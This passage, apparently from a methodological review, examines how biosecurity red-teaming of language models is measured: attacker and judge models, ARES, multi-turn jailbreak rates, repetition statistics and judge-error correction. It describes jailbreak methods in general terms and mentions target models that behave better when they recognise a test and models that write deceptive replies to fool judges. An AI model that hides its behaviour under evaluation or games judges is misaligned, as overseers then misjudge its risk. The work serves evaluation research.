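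It is also unclear how well an attacker model stands in for a person. *SimulatorArena* (2025) checks whether simulated users write messages like those of real users, and whether they lead to the same ratings of AI assistants as real users give. This comparison is possible because people will volunteer to use an ordinary assistant. Nobody has a comparable sample of people who are trying to make a biological weapon, so evaluators have to compare attacker models with experts who imitate such people.

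### When the target recognises a test

The target can distort the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that this can make a model look safer than it would be in use. Two changes that made the scenarios more realistic reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The measure relied on models stating in their reasoning that they were being tested, so it would miss a model that recognised the test without saying so.

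The added realism also made some targets less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, which was now less obvious. A lower score can therefore mean either that the target behaved well or that it missed the opportunity to misbehave.

### Errors that the attacker and judge share

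Evaluators sometimes use one model as both attacker and judge, which is simpler but gives both roles the same gaps in knowledge. If the target gives a wrong laboratory step and the shared model makes the same mistake, the attacker does not question the step and the judge marks it as accurate and harmful. The shared model may also fail to recognise a dangerous detail, in which case the attacker does not follow it up and the judge overlooks it.

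Using two different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and the same was true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

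When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If the same holds for biology, judges will underrate targets that are more accurate than they are on virology questions, and those are the targets evaluators most need to measure correctly.

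Judges can also favour models from their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give these models higher scores, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect on a test for harm is hard to predict, because the target would look more dangerous if the judge overrated an answer's accuracy, but safer if it overrated the answer's responsibility.

One check is to have a second model score the same transcripts. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that work with office software, used Anthropic's Haiku as attacker, target and judge, then had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 of the attempts. The two judges agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm that Haiku had missed, so Haiku's scores had not inflated its success as an attacker. By GPT-5.4's scoring, the number of harmful attempts rose from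 92 to 100. This is reassuring about the scoring, but rescoring existing conversations cannot show what a different attacker would have obtained.

The second model should come from a different family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked a Qwen model's answers to questions that contained misleading appeals to authority. A checker from the same family raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias in the study.

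*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging the scores of several judges removes errors peculiar to one judge but not errors that all the judges share. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful answers, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors all come from the same gap in their knowledge, all three will miss the same 20%. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two attacker models and had three judges score each conversation, which gave 1,086 scores for each target. These scores come from only 362 conversations, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,086 separate tests would be.

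### ARES

Faculty developed ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System, with SecureBio to apply this design to biology. As Clarke describes it, a human expert chooses a topic within biosecurity, and four components do the rest:

- The probe generator writes a varied set of opening questions about the topic.
- The conversation simulator plays a red-teamer and continues each conversation with the target, up to a length the user sets.
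- The rater scores each conversation and gives reasons with citations.
- The orchestrator runs the other components in repeated batches and uses the scores from one batch to guide the opening questions in the next.

The probe generator and the simulator together act as the attacker, and the rater acts as the judge. Clarke does not name the models used for these three components, so readers cannot tell whether the attacker and judge are likely to share blind spots.

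The rater gives separate scores for criteria that include Actionability, Accuracy, Detail, Willingness, Conversation Relevance and Scale of Harm. A target that eagerly gives a wrong answer should therefore score high on Willingness and low on Accuracy. ARES also shows an overall score for each conversation, and a user who looks only at that score won't see this difference.

ARES adapts within each conversation and between batches, which makes it better at finding problems but complicates the statistics. Later batches concentrate on whatever scored highly before, so the share of high-scoring conversations in a run does not estimate how often an ordinary user, or even a malicious one, would get harmful help. The rater's mistakes can also build up. If the rater overrates fluent nonsense on some subject, the system will search for more of it.

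Human experts can correct for some of this. They can sort and filter the conversations, read the ones that look most serious, and take over from the simulator at any point.

### Does ARES measure risk better or just search more?

Faculty tested ARES with seven biology experts from SecureBio and two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Faculty counterbalanced the session order so that practice or fatigue would not favour either tool.

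ARES produced 40 conversations per run and hundreds over the experts' sessions, against a median of five per session by hand. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, though some of the increases were not statistically significant. The clearest was in Willingness, which rose significantly for both models. Several experts said that ARES had found more detailed and actionable answers, but their trust in its automated scores was mixed. (How well automated judges agree with experts is a subject of its own.)

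Clarke's explanation is that ARES covered more ground in the same time and so came across answers that a short manual session would have missed. This is plausible, but it also means that the scores could have risen without ARES being any better at testing a model. If each conversation has a probability p of getting a high score, the chance of at least one high score in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

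If p is 2%, the chance of at least one high score is 10% in five conversations, 55% in 40 and 98% in 200, even though the target is equally dangerous in all three cases. The same percentages apply if the target never gives harmful help and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. An evaluator who looked only at the highest score in a run of 200 would then be almost certain to conclude that a harmless target was dangerous.

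The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who could pursue a conversation at length and may have been more likely to find something in each one. If each automated conversation has a 2% chance of success, 40 of them have a 55% chance of at least one success. Five manual conversations would need about a 15% chance each to match that. Some experts may manage that, but Faculty's results do not include the figures needed to check.

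Whether the extra volume counts as a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find as many problems as possible before release, finding more in the same number of expert hours is an advantage, and ARES may well do that. If the aim is to measure how dangerous a model is, the evaluator has to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the number of conversations. One way would be to give experts equal random samples from both kinds of session without telling them which tool produced each sample. Clarke himself cautions that higher scores need to reflect greater exposure to risk and not differences in the set-up. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. This matters for ARES because the numbers a good search tool produces can be mistaken for measurements.

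The experiment also involved only seven people, too few for precise estimates, as Clarke acknowledges. The experts came from the organisation that helped build ARES, and they could see which tool they were using, so their favourable comments are weaker evidence than an outside group's would be.

Running more conversations also doesn't guarantee wider coverage. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that comparisons between automated and human red-teaming measure how thoroughly each searches a list of harms that developers fixed beforehand. Neither will find a harm missing from the list. In ARES the expert chooses the topic, which allows more freedom than a fixed list, but hundreds of conversations could still cluster around a few related questions. Clarke wants a direct measure of how much of a topic a run has covered, because rising scores do not show this.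 He also says Faculty still has to establish whether feeding scores back into the opening questions consistently helps.

The largest gap is in models with strong safeguards. BioTIER found far fewer refusals in open-weight models than in the strictest commercial ones, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also found very large differences in how well models' protections held up. Results from Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B may not show much about how ARES would perform on the most protected commercial models, and Clarke lists this as an open question. Against such a model, a run of 40 conversations might end in 40 refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds can change what it finds.

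## What several turns add to a single question

Evaluators who favour multi-turn tests argue that single questions, and fixed question sets in general, understate the risk a model poses. Cisco makes this argument about safety tests in general, and *Biorisk-gym* makes it about biology. It has four premises:

1. People who want harmful help will keep trying after a refusal or a partial answer.
2. A target gives more harmful help over a conversation than in reply to one question.
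3. The conversation itself causes the increase, so asking single questions more often would not have the same effect.
4. The extra help would bring someone closer to causing harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since anyone can send a second message. Test results usually support the second, with some striking exceptions. Transcripts can't provide the evidence needed to support the fourth. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because if it is false, evaluators could get the same information with less effort by repeating single questions.

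Whether a static benchmark understates risk also depends on what it measures. *Biorisk-gym* contrasts its approach mainly with multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. These tests measure capability, so they could easily overstate what a user would get from a finished product that refuses or filters dangerous requests. The argument that static benchmarks understate risk is stronger when applied to refusal tests such as BioTIER, in which Marshall and colleagues asked no follow-up questions.

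### Why a longer test gives a higher score

A multi-turn test can produce a higher score than a single question for three reasons. The tester gets more attempts, one of which may succeed. The tester can also learn from the target's replies and adjust later requests. Finally, partial help from several replies can add up to a full answer.

Extra attempts raise the score for the same reason that a longer ARES run is more likely to include a high-scoring conversation. If a target gives harmful help on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is

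1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

or 22.6%, more than four times the rate for a single attempt, even though the attacker has learned nothing.

Some multi-turn tests count successes this way. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety training, used seven multi-turn tests and counted an attack as successful if the judge flagged any turn, so each extra turn counted as another attempt.

Repeating the same request can be surprisingly effective. *Comparison requires valid measurement* took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open-weight model, using settings that made its replies unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 replies as a success. The earlier study had reported a success rate of 31% from asking once and 88% from the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods. The two studies used different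 judges, and many of the requests were not very harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from trying many times.

The 22.6% figure assumes that every goal has the same 5% chance of success. If half the goals have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 5%, but five attempts succeed at least once for only 20.5% of goals. If one goal in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, five attempts succeed on no more goals than one attempt does. The formula therefore gives the most that independent repetition can add. If a target's rate rose from 5% on one attempt to 40% over five turns, with the same goals, repetition alone could not explain the increase.

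*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to model how the chance that an attempt succeeds varies between goals. In this model, when the number of attempts N is large, the share of goals not yet achieved falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by about 60%. If every goal had a 5% chance per attempt, going from 10 attempts to 100 would reduce it by 99%.

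### When the attempts affect each other

In an adaptive conversation, the attempts are not independent. Suppose the attacker's chance of success is 5% on the first turn and rises to 7%, 9%, 11% and 13% as it learns. The chance of at least one success in five turns is then 37.7%, compared with 22.6% if the chance stayed at 5% on every turn.

But the target's responses also depend on the history, and an obviously harmful first request might make it more likely to refuse later ones. If the chance of success started at 5% and fell by one percentage point each turn, five turns would give a 14.2% chance of at least one success, which is lower than five separate chats would give.

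*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) offers some evidence that earlier messages affect later answers. It tested whether pressure to accept a wrong answer to a factual question still affected models after a reset. The lasting effect averaged 0.303 on the study's scale, compared with −0.007 after an equally long but neutral conversation, so the effect came from what the user had said rather than from length alone. A model that gives way on a fact may still refuse a dangerous request, so this result supports the general idea of learning and influence more than any particular estimate for biology.

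### Help that adds up

A conversation can also be dangerous when no single reply is. *BioShield* (2026) proposes a filter for biology models that combines the harmfulness of the current message, the risk accumulated so far and signs of malicious intent into one score. A filter that reads each message separately, or a judge that scores each reply separately, could miss a harmful pattern spread across ten turns.

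Help can sometimes accumulate without a conversation, because someone could ask the same questions in separate chats and combine the answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that models often responded about as well without the full history, partly because many follow-up questions contained enough instruction to stand alone. These were ordinary conversations rather than attempts to get harmful help. If the same is true in biology, a fixed set of questions could measure much of the accumulated help, as long as the judge scored the answers together.

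More turns can even make the help worse. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) starts from the finding that models perform far worse when a user reveals a task piece by piece than when they get the same information all at once. The paper presents a way to train small models to recover 92–100% of their single-turn performance, but notes that even frontier models have the problem. A long conversation might therefore make a target more willing to help but less accurate, and a test that recorded only whether the target complied would miss the drop in accuracy.

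### Giving both tests equal attempts

The fair comparison gives the single-turn test as many attempts as the conversation has turns, with the same goals and the same judge. An evaluator can then separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. The rates in this example are invented:

| Test | Success rate | What explains the increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 5% | |
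| The same message in five separate chats | 20% | More attempts |
| Five separate chats, with the attacker reading each reply before writing the next message | 28% | Learning from replies |
| One conversation of five turns | 33% | The target's memory of the conversation |

An evaluator who ran only the first and last of these tests might attribute all 28 percentage points to the conversation, even though 15 of them came from repetition. The final difference could also be negative if the target became more suspicious as the conversation went on. To measure accumulated help, the judge would have to score all five replies together in every test that produced five.

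*TurnWise* (2026) uses a similar matched design to measure ordinary conversational ability. It compares a model's responses in multi-turn conversations with the same model's responses to equivalent single prompts, so a difference between the two is unlikely to reflect the model's general ability at the task.

Evaluators also have to fix the number of attempts before the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends this, along with reporting success both per attempt and cumulatively. Otherwise an evaluator could run a long test and report whichever stopping point made the result look best. The survey also asks evaluators to state whether one harmful reply counts as success or whether the attacker has to complete a harmful task, since only the second rule requires the model's replies to combine into useful help.

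In some comparisons, multi-turn attacks have had only a small advantage over repeated single-turn attacks. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) found that the two were roughly equally effective.

### Cisco's study of 15 commercial models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. They work for Cisco, which sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and presents the findings as a reason to add protection outside the model. The study covers many kinds of harm, from hate speech to prompt extraction, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

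Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The last column below, which is not from Cisco, gives the number of independent attempts, n, needed to reach the multi-turn rate m if each attempt succeeds at the single-turn rate s, calculated as n = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − s).

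| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | None, because the rate fell |

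About ten independent attempts could produce GPT-5.4's ninefold increase. Such estimates are minimums, because repetition adds less when some goals are harder than others. Conley and Chang do not give the number of turns per attack, so readers can't check whether the attacks were long enough for repetition to explain the increases.

Cisco's earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of the likely length of these conversations. It tested eight open-weight models in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The average success rate rose from 13.11% on single prompts to 64.21% in conversations, an increase that about seven independent attempts could match. For Qwen3-32B, though, the rate rose from 12.70% to 86.18%. Matching that would take at least 14.6 attempts, more than a typical conversation contained, so repetition probably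 doesn't explain the whole increase. Sending the same single prompts several times would have helped test this, but Chang and colleagues left that to future research.

All of these calculations assume that the two kinds of test had the same goals, which was probably not the case in the 2025 study. Chang and colleagues drew 1,024 single prompts at random from a proprietary database, but built the conversations around 96 separately defined goals, with five approaches to each.

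Conley and Chang do not state that they matched the goals in the 2026 study. The 15 models had a total of 1,456 conversations, or about 97 each, with nearly five attacks per conversation. This closely resembles the 2025 design of 96 goals and five approaches. If the 2026 study used the same design, its multi-turn rates depend on fewer than 100 goals, while the single-turn rates come from 2,006 prompts that Cisco selected partly because such prompts tended to succeed.

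The results for Amazon's models also suggest a mismatch. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell by 26 percentage points in the multi-turn test, and the rates for Nova Lite and Nova Micro each fell by about 34 points, even though extra attempts cannot reduce the chance of at least one success. Different goals would explain the fall more simply than the alternatives, which are that the Nova models might have become more likely to refuse as the conversations went on, or that the attacker model might have been worse at writing prompts than the people who compiled the database. Different goals would also make it impossible to say how much of GPT-5.4's increase came from the conversation.

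Conley and Chang's main conclusion is that a model's single-turn rate is a poor guide to its multi-turn rate. This is true of their two tests. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a study from outside the security industry, found a milder version of the same pattern. Models' single-turn and multi-turn scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. But GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

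A change in ranking doesn't prove that conversations expose a separate weakness, because repeated attempts alone can also change the ranking. Suppose Model A always gives harmful help for 10% of goals and never for the rest, while Model B has a 5% chance of giving it on any goal. With one attempt per goal, Model A looks worse, at 10% compared with 5%. After five independent attempts per goal, Model A is still at 10%, but Model B has reached 22.6%.

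The comparison between the two Grok settings is more informative, because Conley and Chang gave both the same tests. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before replying, lowered the single-turn rate by about 10 percentage points and the multi-turn rate by about 45. If each multi-turn attack were equivalent to 5.1 independent attempts, as the figures with reasoning off imply, the multi-turn rate with reasoning on should have been about 75%, but it was 43.47%. Reasoning may have been especially useful for detecting where a conversation was heading, or it may have helped more with the particular goals in the multi-turn test. Either way, someone who saw only the single-turn results would have badly underestimated the setting's effect.

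Combining the two rates hides this kind of difference. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe a public Cisco leaderboard that gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight. On the figures above, Nova 2 Lite would score 79%, and so would a model with its two rates swapped. They also warn that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off, so a score may partly reflect those filters rather than the model.

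### Biorisk-gym

*Biorisk-gym* applies the argument to biology. Aanika Dalal, Aditya Kasarla and Kailer Laino of UT Austin built it at a three-day hackathon in April 2026 (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, 2026). They spent $15 on access to models and call it a prototype, not yet a rule-in test.

They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one for six turns against Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The first message in a scenario was the same for every target, and the attacker model wrote the other five in response to the conversation. The judge saw the whole transcript but scored only the latest reply, from 1 to 4 on engagement, specificity and accuracy. The formula was

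score = engagement × (specificity + accuracy) / 32

The highest possible score is 4 × (4 + 4) / 32 = 1. Dalal and colleagues call this number "uplift", but it measures only the content of a reply. High specificity can also make up for low accuracy. A fully engaged, highly specific answer with the lowest accuracy rating would score 4 × (4 + 1) / 32 = 0.625, above Haiku's average peak.

For each conversation, the study reports the peak, meaning the highest score of any single reply, and the turn on which it came:

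| Target | Average peak score | Peaks after the first turn | Expected if turn order made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.716 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.458 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.047 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Fourteen of the 36 peaks (38.9%) came after the first turn. Dalal and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests "systematically underestimate" how vulnerable a model is to sustained pressure.

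The last column shows why this doesn't follow. If the six turns were interchangeable, with scores differing only by chance and no ties, the peak would be equally likely to fall on any turn. Five-sixths of the peaks (about 83%, or 30 of 36) would then come after the first turn even without escalation. The observed number is 14, less than half of that. Llama, which the study describes as having the strongest escalation pattern, matches the chance figure exactly.

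The results suggest that the first reply tended to be the most harmful, but ties may have distorted the count. The formula allows only 19 different scores, so two replies in a conversation could easily share the highest score. If the software assigned ties to the earliest turn, as programs often do, it would have overcounted first-turn peaks.

This problem appears in Sonnet's results. The lowest score on the stated scale is 1 × (1 + 1) / 32 = 0.0625, but Sonnet's average peak was 0.047, so some of its replies must have received zeros, which the scale does not include. The reported standard error is also 0.047, and when no score is negative, an average can equal its standard error only if exactly one score is above zero. The figures fit eleven peaks of zero and one of 0.5625, since 0.5625 / 12 = 0.0469.

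If a conversation's peak score was zero, all six turns tied at zero. Eleven of Sonnet's twelve "first-turn" peaks are therefore probably ties and provide no information about escalation. Dalal and colleagues read the pattern as a sign of robust multi-turn safety. Sonnet may well have refused every message in those conversations, which would be a good result, but the zeros could also have come from replies that the judge failed to score. Without those eleven conversations, 14 of the remaining 25 peaks (56%) came after the first turn, which is still below 83%.

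It is also unclear which model was the attacker and judge, because the paper names Haiku in one place and appears to name Llama in another. Both were also targets, so either way one of the three targets was attacked and scored by a copy of itself.

Even a correct count of peaks would not establish how much the later turns added, because the study reports when the peaks occurred but not how far they exceeded the first reply's score. The highest of six scores can never be lower than the first, and a later peak could be higher by a wide margin or by one point on one rating. A peak also doesn't measure accumulated help, because it is the score of a single reply. Six modest replies that together formed a complete answer would have a lower peak than one fairly good reply followed by five refusals.

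The prototype would be a fairer test if it also sent each scenario's opening message to each target six times, in separate chats. This would be easy to add and would produce 216 replies, as many as the 36 conversations did. If the peaks from the conversations were clearly higher than the peaks from the repeated openings, the later turns would have added something beyond the effect of repetition.

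## Automated scoring and its errors

An attack success rate is a count of a judge's verdicts. To decide whether a reply is harmful, the judge has to assess whether the target engaged with the request, whether the reply is correct, and whether it is specific enough to matter.

Suppose a beginner asks a model how to bake bread, and consider three possible replies. The first, "I can't help with that," is a refusal. The second, "Mix flour, water and yeast, then bake," answers correctly but is too vague to help much. The third, "Stir the yeast into boiling water and leave it for ten minutes," gives a specific answer but ruins the loaf, because boiling water kills yeast. A judge with no knowledge of baking might well give the third reply the highest score.

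Whether a model engaged with a request is usually the easiest thing to recognise, because it shows in the wording, while judging whether the reply is correct takes knowledge of the subject. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic safety judges, cites earlier studies in which many supposedly harmful replies turned out to be invented or useless in practice. It also cites evidence that some models write deceptive replies that sound harmful and fool the judge.

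### One score or several

A holistic score is a single number for how harmful a reply is overall, while a narrow check covers one property, such as whether a particular statement is correct. Suppose a judge rates two replies from 0 to 10 on engagement, correctness and specificity. The first gets 10, 1 and 10, and the second gets 7, 7 and 7. Both average 7, but the first is detailed and mostly wrong, so only the second might help anyone. ARES keeps such ratings separate, though its users had mixed trust in them, while the formula in *Biorisk-gym* lets high specificity make up for low accuracy. An evaluator could instead require a minimum on every rating, which the first reply would fail.

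Narrow checks can mislead too. If every check counts equally, a bread recipe that leaves out the yeast could still pass nine checks out of ten and score 90%.

An evaluator also has to combine the scores of several replies into one result for the conversation. In these invented conversations, the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10:

| Conversation | Scores | Peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 2.3 |
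| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| A, continued for six more refusals | 1, 1, 9, then nine scores of 1 | 9 | 1.7 |

Conversation A looks safer than B when scored by its average, and safer still if the attacker keeps asking after getting what it wanted. Scoring by the peak avoids this problem because later refusals don't undo an answer the target has already given.

A conversation's peak score, the highest given to any one reply, is more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes than its average score. Suppose all six replies in a conversation deserve a 2, and the judge gives each one a 1, 2 or 3 at random. The average will still be about 2, but the peak will be about 2.9, because at least one reply will probably get a 3 by luck. Longer conversations inflate the peak more because they give the judge more chances to score a reply too high. Evaluators can report both figures along with the number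 of turns.

### False alarms and missed answers

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 misses 10% of harmful replies and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of harmless replies.

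A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds small, but many multi-turn tests count a conversation as a success if the judge flags any reply in it. If the target behaves perfectly for six turns and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.114

or 11.4%. Over 30 turns, the default limit in Petri, it is 45%.

The judge's errors within a conversation probably aren't fully independent. If it misreads one reply, it may misread the next for the same reason, so its false alarms will bunch together in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every reply in a conversation or none, the false-alarm rate per conversation stays at 2%, the same as the rate per reply. Evaluators therefore have to measure the error rate on whole conversations, because they can't work it out from the rate for a single reply.

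*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation. In one comparison, the method that generated the most replies per request had the highest apparent success rate, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can remove the average effect of the errors. Let θ be the true share of harmful conversations. The judge flags most of these, plus a few of the harmless ones:

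observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of conversations. The corrected rate is

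(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 = 0.082

or 8.2%. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would have flagged 74 harmful ones and 46 harmless ones, so 38% of its flags would be wrong. This happens even with a fairly good judge, because harmless conversations greatly outnumber harmful ones.

With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third. A target that never gives harmful help would score 5%, and one that gives it 70% of the time would score 64.5%. Raw scores therefore understate the difference between well-protected and poorly protected models.

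The corrected rate can still be quite uncertain, because the evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from a limited number of expert labels. Suppose the estimates above came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the true rate, even with 1,000 test conversations. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. With a fixed number of labels, their allocation rule would call for about five harmless conversations for every harmful one.

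The formula can also produce an impossible rate. If the same judge flagged only 3% of conversations, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. Lee and colleagues set such results to zero. A negative result might be due to chance, but it could also mean that the judge is more accurate on this target than on the labelled sample.

### When the judge errs more on one target

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the labelled sample and the test have different shares of harmful conversations, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is useful in biology, where a random sample of a well-protected model's conversations might contain almost nothing harmful.

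The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between targets. Suppose two targets each give harmful help in 5% of conversations, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first target but only 0.88 for the second, which writes long, technical replies even when they are harmless. The judge will flag 9.3% of the first target's conversations and 15.9% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both with the first target's error rates, the results are 5% and 12.8%, which wrongly makes the second target look more than twice as dangerous as the first.

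Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this in biology. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a standard academic benchmark. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows how far ahead of Qwen each method put it:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
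|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its confidence intervals excluded the true value. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A value of zero means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. The correction formula divides by this number, so when it is small, slight errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

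Statistical correction cannot fully make up for a judge that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful, such as −63.5 to +52.8 for Mistral Large. Another method, which starts from the expert labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead, roughly three times the true difference.

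These were exam questions with known answers, and the models were small, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an adversarial test. But an adversarial test may well be harder to judge, because it has no answer key.

### RAND's autograder

RAND, an American research organisation, tried automated scoring on biology early. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, June 2025) tested 11 models on knowledge questions and on writing instructions for common laboratory techniques. An autograder, a model that scores open-ended answers against a rubric, marked the results. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 did best, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. In preliminary checks the autograder reached "parity with human experts", but Persaud and colleagues wrote that they needed a more rigorous study of its accuracy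 before drawing firm conclusions.

A follow-up by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested newer autograders on 48 questions and answers from that work. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, had written all the answers. Three biologists with doctorates had graded each answer against a checklist of between one and 22 items, and Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three grades as the correct score. They then measured how far each grader was from it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

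| Grader | Average error, whole checklist at once | Average error, one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| People without biology expertise | 0.187 | Not tested |

On a ten-item checklist, an error of 0.12 is slightly more than one item. GPT-4.1 marked the whole set in 16 seconds for about $0.16, while each of the three non-experts took about four hours and cost $240. GPT-4.1 was also more accurate than the non-experts in the table, but its lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points in the strictest analysis, a difference that could be due to chance.

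The larger models did slightly better when given the whole checklist at once, and the smaller ones did better with one item at a time, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. Splitting a general rubric into finer criteria clearly reduced accuracy on another of the study's tasks, scoring replies to harmful requests, where GPT-4.1's average error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. Narrow checks therefore make a score easier to interpret but not necessarily more accurate.

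The study leaves several gaps for adversarial testing. An average error of 0.12 doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed answers. The comparison with non-experts doesn't show that the autograder matches experts, because that would require knowing how far each biologist's scores were from those of the other two. One small model wrote every answer, so the results don't show whether the autograder would be as accurate on a stronger target.

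### Newer judges in biology

Later studies of automated biology judges had encouraging results, though none tested adversarial conversations. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well AI systems handle laboratory protocols, had two experts independently score 30% of the responses without seeing who or what had produced the other scores. The experts' average scores were within two percentage points of the judges' on every task checked. This is good evidence that the judges were not too generous or too strict overall. It is weaker evidence about individual scores, because a judge that overrated half the answers by 20 points and underrated the other half by 20 would still match the experts' average.

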